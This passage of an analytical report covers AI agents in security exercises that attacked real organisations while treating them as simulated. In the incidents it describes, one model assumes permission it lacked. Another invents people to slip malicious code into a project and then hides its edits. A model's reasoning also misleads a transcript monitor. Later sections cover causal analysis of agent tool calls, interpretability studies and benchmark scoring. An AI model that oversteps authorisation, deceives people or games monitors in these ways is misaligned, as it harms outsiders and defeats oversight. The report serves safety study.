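The internal research model was more careful, at least at first. It spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and ran tests to find out. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage site seemed to be missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. The model counted 31% of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy that saw them one at a time counted 66%. When the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation.

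Afterwards, the researchers told the model that it had explained away evidence that the situation was real, and asked whether this was biased. It admitted to at least some bias every time. This is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the question was leading.

The model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, turned out to be unusual. When the researchers re-ran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs. Replacing the real company's name with a fictional one reduced the rate to zero. Starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real raised it to 100%.

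How reassuring the 5.5% figure is depends on whether a model that carries on once is likely to keep carrying on. If each block of ten actions gave an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 43%,

and within 500 actions it would be about 94%. If a run that continues past the first warning tends to ignore later ones too, the model might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

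Instructions that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment was broken made a much larger difference. With them, it gave up within four turns of losing its target in every run. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also tried to leave, but its command didn't work. Neither model seems to have been determined to attack outsiders, and a working exit might have prevented both incidents.

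### Opus 4.7 and permission

Opus 4.7 generally recognised that it was on the real internet. When the researchers asked whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, and 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the company's system. It usually justified this by saying that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, since the system was reachable from the exercise and shared a name with the fictional target.

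The model wasn't very sure of this. When asked to divide its confidence among three explanations, it gave an average of 47% to such an arrangement, 27% to a system built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. When asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had no such permission. Unprompted, it questioned ownership and authorisation in only 1.5% of resampled runs.

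The researchers then edited what the model read about the real company. The table shows how often the model afterwards acted on the company's system. "Intrusive actions" include changing data, scanning the system and trying to get around a login.

| What the researchers added | Any action on the real system | Intrusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% | 17% |
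| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Both models responded better to plain statements than to evidence they had to interpret, which may explain why Opus 4.7 responded to the edit about permission while Mythos 5 didn't respond to the edits about whether its target was real. The notice told Opus 4.7 directly that access was forbidden, while Mythos 5 mostly had to infer from certificates and similar clues that its target was real. When the researchers told Mythos 5 outright that a host was live, or reminded it of the limits of its task, its behaviour changed too.

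### What the activations showed

Anthropic also looked for differences between what the models wrote and what they represented internally. It used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences, and the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

While Mythos 5 was describing its surroundings as simulated, the template lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The autoencoder's explanations suggested that something was real at 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where the model explicitly referred to a simulation, although the surrounding text expressed no such doubt. In one case, the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's explanation described a real one.

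These results are hard to interpret. Autoencoders can invent details, and single words reveal little about what a model represents. The word "real" in an explanation may also reflect the page's text, which would be the same in a good imitation of a payment page. The assessment doesn't report how often the autoencoder produces the same word when a model is in a simulation and describes it correctly, so the 19% figure has no baseline for comparison.

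The researchers also examined answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless. In 103 of 2,430 answers (4%), the autoencoder repeatedly produced explanations about rationalising, such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the autoencoder may only have described the text, because the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation.

In the research model, Anthropic found the same signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model said it wouldn't attack a real target and then carried on. It found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its target was real and stopped. This comparison makes the finding somewhat more convincing, though ten answers are very few.

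Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the models' statements didn't fully match their internal states. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It places more trust in the models' reasoning and answers, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But relying on them assumes that a model knows why it acted and reports this honestly, and Mythos 5's contradictory answers are a good reason to doubt that assumption.

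### How the reasoning misled a monitor

Anthropic tested whether an existing monitor, which uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to treat the attacks as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50% of them.

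However, hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. The monitor flagged the internal research model's incident only because the model had written about the harm it caused, and it flagged nothing when that reasoning was hidden. A command sent to a practice target can look just like one sent to a stranger's server, so an investigator may not be able to tell from the tool calls alone that an attack took place.

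Other safeguards would have done better. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's products would have stopped all three incidents the company studied in depth, and newer monitors built to detect escapes from a test environment reliably caught them.

### Repeating the attack in simulation

Seven runs are too few to show how common this behaviour is. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises in which a model could find the flag only by going outside the permitted area, and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

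Another AI model ran each exercise and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages don't estimate how the models behave in ordinary use. A deeper problem is that in every harmful run, the model correctly described at least part of its situation as fake. An attack on a system that a model correctly identifies as simulated is less worrying than an attack on a real system that it mistakes for a simulation, but a model that can't reliably tell them apart shouldn't assume that an attack is harmless.

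Which models attacked most often depended on the task. In exercises that a model could finish only by crossing the boundary of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70%, according to Anthropic's figures, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try. In a test based on the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's released models repeated the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

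Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or application was simulated, which was true. Training in many such settings may have made models too ready to assume they are in a simulation when unsure.

### AISI's live and simulated tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found similar behaviour both on the live internet and in a complete simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

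Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. By contrast, Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the incidents that Anthropic studied.

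Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. Open access explains how the agents could reach real people, but not why the agents deceived those people. Most runs with the same access didn't lead to an attack. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35.

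In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated the entire exercise, including the results of Astra's actions, so nothing it did could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never completed one. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

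Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The 29.2% figure doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous than Mythos 5, which took unauthorised actions in about 21% of its live runs. The exercises were different, and AISI counted completed attacks for Astra but any unauthorised action for Mythos 5. A human maintainer could refuse the code in the live test, whereas a language model wrote the maintainers' replies in the simulation, so Astra's success rate may have depended partly on how easily the simulated maintainers gave in.

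AISI is also unsure what the agents believed in either test. It can't say when the agents in the live test understood that they were acting in the real world, and it considers Astra's possible awareness of the simulation the main limitation of the later test.

### What the open connection determined

The open network connection made Mythos 5's act an attack on real organisations. If the network had been closed, the same attempt to publish a package would not have reached anyone.

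Each model's internal mechanism determined how it responded to the evidence it saw. Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model were all told they had no internet access, but they reached the internet anyway. One dismissed signs that the systems were real, one accepted them but assumed it had permission, and one ran tests and misread the results. The tasks also differed, so the mechanisms don't fully explain the differences in behavior. But when Anthropic gave different models the same part of the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined only about 23% of the time.

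The two influences are harder to separate here than in the payment example. A mock bank interface can return the same reply as a live one, but a closed network couldn't have returned the replies of thousands of real websites. A run on a closed network could have matched the real one until about action 30, when Mythos 5 reached the internet, but after that the model would have read different text. The open connection therefore determined whom the model could harm and also provided the evidence the model misread.

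### Moral luck

If the connection had been closed, nobody would have investigated Mythos 5's run so closely, and it might have counted as an ordinary test result. Whether the run would then have deserved a milder verdict is a question of *moral luck*, a problem Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel introduced in papers in 1976.

Nagel observed that we usually think people are to blame only for what they can control, yet we also blame them for results that depend on chance. In one of his examples, a driver neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, he is to blame for the child's death. If no child appears, he is guilty only of carelessness, though he drove the same way. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel something different from a bystander's regret, and we would think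 less of him if he didn't.

Some of what followed Mythos 5's upload was luck, like the first driver's. The systems that installed the package apparently belonged to companies that were looking for malware. If a hospital had installed it, the consequences could have been much worse, but the model's reasoning and actions up to that point would have been the same.

The open connection was partly a different kind of luck, which Nagel called luck in one's circumstances. His example is a man who became a concentration camp officer but would have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. A model on a closed network would never have had to decide what to do about genuine certificates and real companies, so we could infer little from its clean record about how it would have decided.

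Nagel also discussed luck in what sort of person one is. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, and only one had practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish. Anthropic released the other, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Even if models can't be blamed for anything, people made this choice and can answer for it.

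Responding to Nagel, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued that a murderer and a would-be murderer whose bullet hits a passing bird instead are equally blameworthy, although the murderer is to blame for more things. Similarly, a contained run should count as heavily against a model as a live one if the model had the same evidence and handled it the same way. But only the live run has victims, whom Anthropic had to notify and help.

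A contained attack may still be less bad than a live one. An actor who fires a prop gun at a colleague does nothing wrong if they have checked that it is a prop, but is reckless if they haven't. Similarly, a simulated attack by GPT-6 Astra may be harmless role-play if the model had good grounds for thinking that its targets were simulated. If it ignored evidence that they were real, or didn't care, it was right only by luck. The 29.2% figure doesn't distinguish these cases.

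Live runs also provide better evidence than simulated ones. A real system has no simulation flaws, so a model that attacks it can't have been responding to one. This is a reason to learn more from live incidents when they happen, but not to blame a model more for them.

Moral luck applies more clearly to the people who run the tests, since they can certainly be careless. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI exercise in which another configuration mistake gave two models more access to a simulated company's network than AISI had intended. This gave the models a head start on the test but exposed nobody outside it. That wasn't only good luck, because AISI had run the whole exercise with the internet switched off.

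## Explaining an act by the model and its tools together

A model's mechanism seems to determine whether an agent emitted a payment call, but not whether the agent paid the supplier. A more exact definition of "determine" shows when this is true.

### When a mechanism fixes a description

A mechanism *fixes* an act description over a set of tool contexts if the description stays true in all of them, or stays false in all of them, while the mechanism's activity stays the same. This definition combines ideas from several fields and has no single source. In symbols, let m be the mechanism's activity, including its input and the output that the decoder picks. Let C be a set of tool contexts, and let D(m, c) be 1 if the description is true in context c and 0 if it is false. Then m fixes D over C if

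D(m, c) = D(m, c′) for every c and c′ in C.

Because m includes the input, all the contexts in C must share the same tool description. They can differ in what code runs, what credentials the harness adds and what systems the call reaches.

Whether a mechanism fixes what an agent does depends on the description of the act and the set of contexts, C. Suppose C contains the live bank interface, the test account, the mock and the printing program. The mechanism fixes "emitted the payment call" over this set, because that description is true in all four contexts. It doesn't fix "paid the supplier", which can be true only with the live interface. If we remove the live interface, the mechanism fixes "paid the supplier" as false. If C contains only live interfaces connected to well-funded accounts at reliable banks, the mechanism fixes it as true.

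The claim is trivial if the set of contexts C is small enough. If C contains only one context, the mechanism determines every description over C. Cohen makes a similar point with a robot that arranges dominoes. In some arrangements, one domino's fall guarantees another's. But if the robot puts every domino in an exact position before the push, only one outcome is possible, so each domino's final state "determines" the final state of all the others, even those it never touches. Cohen concludes that determination isn't enough for causation.

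The set should therefore include contexts that could realistically occur, even if nobody intends them. A company that plans to test its agent only with mocks should include the live interface if a configuration mistake could connect the agent to it. A reasonable set for Anthropic's 2026 security tests would have included an open internet connection.

### A causal model of the payment

A causal model shows which variables depend on which others. The payment example needs six: the network's internal state, its output, the tool execution, permission, and two act descriptions, each of which is either true or false. For the first call an agent makes, the model looks like this:

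internal state → output → "paid the supplier" ← tool execution

"paid the supplier" → "made an authorised payment" ← permission

No arrow runs from tool execution to the internal state, because nothing runs until the call is complete.

Permission here means the company's actual consent, such as a manager's approval. A permission check in the harness is part of tool execution, because it can stop a call. The check's result can differ from the company's consent, as when the harness allows a payment that nobody approved or blocks one that the manager approved.

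Some of the arrows in the model are causal in the ordinary sense, but the arrow from permission isn't. A manager's approval is part of what it is for a payment to be authorised. The model can still include this arrow, because we can ask whether the description "authorised payment" would still be true if the manager had refused.

The model also depends on how we define its variables. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on mechanistic interpretability, argues that defining causal variables is a subjective step that comes before causal inference. One investigator might count the supplier as paid when money leaves the company's account, and another only when the supplier's bank accepts the order. They could read the same logs and disagree about whether the supplier was paid on Friday. We can't choose between these definitions from the logs alone, though the legal rules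 for bank transfers favour the second.

### How much uncertainty each part removes

Information theory offers a way to measure how far the mechanism settles a description. Uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible answers and p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

Suppose we know everything about the mechanism's activity, including that the output was a payment call, but not which of the four contexts received it. If the four are equally likely and money reaches the supplier in only one, the uncertainty about whether a payment occurred is

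−(¼ log₂ ¼ + ¾ log₂ ¾) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Learning the tool context removes all of it. The table compares this with two other descriptions.

| Act description | Contexts in which it is true | Uncertainty if we know only the mechanism | Uncertainty if we also know the tool context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitted a payment call | 4 of 4 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Changed an account balance | 2 of 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
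| Paid the supplier | 1 of 4 | 0.81 bits | 0 bits |

If every context in the set has some chance of occurring, the uncertainty in the third column is zero exactly when the mechanism fixes the description. Low uncertainty isn't enough. If 97% of calls reached the live interface, the uncertainty about payment would fall to 0.19 bits, and an accountant could usually assume that a call meant a payment, but the mechanism still wouldn't fix whether it did.

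The share of a payment that we would attribute to the mechanism from these numbers depends on the mix of cases, even if the network and the bank work in exactly the same way. Suppose the agent makes the payment call for 70% of invoices and asks the user a question about the rest, and the four contexts remain equally likely. For a randomly chosen invoice, the uncertainty about payment is 0.67 bits. Knowing what the model wrote removes 0.10 bits on average, while knowing the tool context removes 0.45. Now suppose that 99% of calls reach the live interface and the agent pays half of the invoices. Knowing what the model wrote then removes 0.96 bits out of 1, while knowing the context removes only 0.01.

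### A function from contexts to acts

One could give the mechanism a larger role by saying that it fixes a *function* that assigns an act to each context. For the payment call, the act is a payment if the call goes to the live interface and printing a line of text if it goes to the printing program. The tools then determine which of these acts the model performs.

This resembles the distinction in the philosophy of language between an expression's *character* and its *content*, which David Kaplan drew in "Demonstratives" (circulated in 1977, published in 1989). The character of "I" is a rule that picks out whoever is speaking. If Ann and Bob both say "I am hungry", their sentences have the same character but different contents, because one is about Ann and the other about Bob. If Bob tells Ann "You are hungry", his sentence has the same content as hers but a different character.

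Kaplan wasn't writing about software, so the comparison with tool calls is a reconstruction. The same call can result in different acts when sent to a live interface and to a mock, just as "I am hungry" has different contents when two people say it. An agent could also pay the same supplier through either of two banks that require different call formats, much as Ann and Bob can express the same content in different words.

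The comparison supports the mechanism less than it seems to. For a single call, the function depends only on the text, so any network that produced send_payment(supplier, 500) would have the same function, even if it computed the call in a completely different way. Also, a competent English speaker knows the rule for "I", but an agent need not know what its call would do in each context.

The idea works better over several steps, where the function assigns a next call to each reply. One network might check the payment after reading "pending" and email the supplier after reading "success", while another emails the supplier in both cases. The two networks differ even if they made the same first call, and interpretability could help explain why. But once a tool's reply enters the input, the mechanism's activity varies across contexts. Only the weights stay the same, and they determine how the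 network would respond to each possible history, usually as a set of probabilities.

No developer can test more than a small part of this function. If each call can return any of ten replies, five calls can produce 100,000 histories. An agent that correctly handles every reply from a mock tool may never have encountered the error that a live bank's system returns when an account is frozen. Tests need tools that respond as the agent works. *Prefix Executability* (2026) uses 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a benchmark whose tools keep track of earlier changes, so the researchers could directly observe whether an agent recovered from a failed step.

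### Varying the mechanism and the tools separately

Based on the causal model, researchers could change the activations and the tool execution independently. Suppose they find a change to the activations that lowers the probability of a payment call from 0.7 to 0.2. They run the agent with and without this change. Half of each set of runs uses a live interface that moves small sums between the company's own accounts, and the other half uses a mock. The table shows the expected results if the live interface carries out every call.

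| Activations | Program | Runs with a payment call | Runs in which money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Live | 70% | 70% |
| Unchanged | Mock | 70% | 0% |
| Changed | Live | 20% | 20% |
| Changed | Mock | 20% | 0% |

To see what the activations and the program each contribute, the researchers need to record both the calls and whether money moved. If they recorded only whether money moved, the mock runs would suggest that the activations make no difference, and if they recorded only the calls, the program would seem irrelevant.

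If researchers replace the program behind a tool but keep the tool's description the same, the two runs usually diverge after the first reply. Researchers can delay this by recording the live tool's replies and having the mock tool return the same text. They can also edit a reply and resample the agent from that point without executing its next call. This tests how the model's internal mechanism responds to evidence. For example, when Anthropic told Mythos 5 that a host was live, the model abandoned its original plan.

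*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that tests that change one thing at a time can miss a cause when another cause would have been enough by itself. Suppose a company has accidentally connected two programs to the payment call, and each would pay the supplier if the other hadn't already done so. Replacing just one of them with a mock doesn't stop the payment, so a researcher who tests each separately might conclude that neither matters, even though replacing both would stop it.

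The paper also warns that these dependencies don't always form chains. For example, a fault in the bank's interface might make the agent's first call fail, so the agent retries and the second call pays the supplier. The retry depends on the fault, and the payment depends on the retry. But the payment doesn't depend on the fault, because without the fault the first call would have paid the supplier. An investigator who tested each link separately could wrongly blame the fault for the payment.

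### Do activations help predict the effect of an edit?

Reading activations would be especially useful if it could replace some of these experiments. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps AI models predict how an edit to another model's prompt will affect its behaviour. The researchers built CHIVE, a system in which an AI investigator looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour then occurs.

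In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses. The names "max" and "min" had evidently misled the model.

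Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15 points. Another AI model read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also query one of three tools that read Gemma's activations, up to five times per claim. The tools were a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

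The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the chance that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
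| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. Giving Opus more queries or more activations per query didn't improve its score either.

The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% for edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% for edits that didn't. The autoencoder's explanations usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues found a statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that had an effect.

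In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma made a tool call requesting the goals of a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as a default value in the description of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from requesting "xqc", so Gemma had copied the name from there. But the autoencoder's explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered from 56% to 32% its estimate of the chance that changing the default would affect the tool call.

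The same kinds of tools have helped researchers find hidden behaviours that others had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because such training leaves traces that don't match anything in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often in the prompt, so a predictor can use it without looking at activations.

The study doesn't show that activations are useless for explaining acts. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes. The predictors could also read activations but not change them. Changing activations would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were predicting. Some edits may also have effects that nobody could predict from any amount of reading.

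In a post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues discuss the implications for Anthropic's published assessments of its models. An assessment might state that a model "viewed" bypassing a permission check as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the check had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence until researchers have tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

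Asking the model may not avoid the problem. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data to predict Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and reversing the roles gave the same result. Both models improved with training, but neither showed any sign that it could draw on special knowledge of its own internal state.

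### When a finding carries over to new tools

If a company studies its agent with one payment tool and then connects another with the same description, its findings about the activations behind the first call still apply, but its findings about payments may not. If the description changes too, even the findings about activations may fail, much as some probes fail when a list changes format.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability findings fail in new settings because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use a hierarchy of three kinds of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Applied to the payment agent, the questions would be:

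- **Association:** Do certain activations tend to occur before payment calls? A probe can answer this.
- **Intervention:** Does changing those activations change how often the agent makes a payment call? Activation patching or steering can answer this for the prompts that researchers test.
- **Counterfactual:** Would the agent have withheld *this* payment if those activations had been different? This requires further assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

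People investigating a real payment usually want to know whether the agent would still have made it if something had been different. Resampling can show that an agent pays in 20% of new runs after an edit, but this doesn't show what the agent would have done in the original run with that edit.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. The figure partly reflects how they interpreted words such as "encodes", which some researchers use without meaning to make a causal claim. They also cite more direct evidence of problems, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question.

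Even the right kind of experiment may leave several explanations possible. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Similarly, if a payment tool's description always contains the word "live" when its key starts with "sk_live_", researchers who never separate the two can't tell which one the agent relies on.

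*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated network. Roughly, changing a variable in the simple model must have the same result as making the corresponding change inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose the theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a system with two inputs, each 0 or 1. An intermediate variable copies the first input, and the output copies that variable, so the second input has no effect. Suppose the inputs are always equal, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. A simplified model in which the *second* input produces the output then passes every test, predicting the right output both for these pairs and when researchers set the intermediate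 variable themselves. But for the inputs (1, 0), the real output is 1 and the simplified model predicts 0.

An agent might ask for approval before paying because a tool's description contains the word "live" or because the agent can read a live key. A researcher could conclude that the agent checks the key when it only reads the description. The mistake wouldn't matter until someone connected a live key to a tool described as a test and the agent paid without asking.

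One reply to the post suggests stating explicitly that the simplified model applies only when the two inputs are equal. The post's author accepts that this condition would make the model's predictions correct but denies that it would make the model a good explanation of the mechanism. This seems right, since the model would still be wrong about the cause. Stating the condition is enough for a claim about fixing, however, because such a claim is only that a description has the same truth value across a given set of contexts, and it doesn't have to explain why.

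### Checking the calls and what they changed

A benchmark for tool use needs a rule for which records show that an agent did what the user asked, so it raises the same question in practice. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, 2025) describes a widely used benchmark that tests both single calls and tasks with several steps. For single calls, the benchmark can compare the structure of the model's call with that of a correct one.

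*CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined how the leaderboard checks longer tasks. The leaderboard runs the model's calls on one copy of a simulated service, such as a file system or a trading account, and a set of reference calls on another. After each turn, a state-based check compares the visible data in the two copies. A response-based check looks for the results of the reference calls among the results the model received. This check matters for calls that only read information, since they leave the data unchanged.

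Neither check examines the calls themselves. An agent that deletes a file and then recreates it can get the same score as one that never touched it. If a simulated bank recorded only balances, paying a supplier twice and getting one payment refunded would look the same as paying once. The leaderboard's simulated user never answers questions, so an agent that stops to ask before deleting a file fails the turn. In 322 of the 734 turns in the basic set of tasks, the reference solution does something destructive without asking for confirmation.

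Kovalenko and Redchych wrote a scorer that replays each call and compares the data before and after the call. The ranking of 11 open models hardly changed, but the leading model lost 14.5 points because it had made destructive calls that nobody had requested.

The same method showed that 49 of the benchmark's 128 functions changed something. Deciding which changes were *destructive* required judgement. Two people and two language models labelled the functions separately and disagreed about some, including whether removing an empty folder counts as deleting data. So even a complete record of what changed can fail to settle which descriptions of an act are true.

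The 128 function descriptions contain no mention that a call deletes, sends or pays. Adding labels for these effects made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested, although other changes to a tool's description can strongly affect which tool a model picks. Telling an agent that a call is destructive may therefore not affect whether it makes the call.

### Matching claims to evidence

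Interpretability can help with only some of the questions an auditor might ask about what the payment agent did last Friday. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing causal, falsifiable explanations of neural networks at the level of the model. Such an explanation can cover why the network produced a payment call, but not how the bank responded, because the response happened outside the model.

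The table shows the evidence the auditor would need for each claim. "It meant to pay" is the hardest to establish, because activations are difficult to interpret and what an intention is about may depend partly on the model's surroundings or training. The last claim combines the others, so it needs all of their evidence.

| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs | How the auditor could still be misled |
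|---|---|---|
| "It emitted a payment call" | The text of the model's output | The harness may have changed the text before recording it |
| "It meant to pay" | Activations, along with experiments that change them or edit the input | The activations may reflect the topic of payment and not a goal |
| "It paid" | Tool logs, checked against the bank's records | A mock may have returned "success" |
| "It was authorised" | Permission records that cover the time of the call | Someone may have withdrawn approval without updating the record |
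| "It knowingly made an unauthorised payment" | Activations and experiments, tool logs and permission records | The agent may have read a false statement that the payment had approval |
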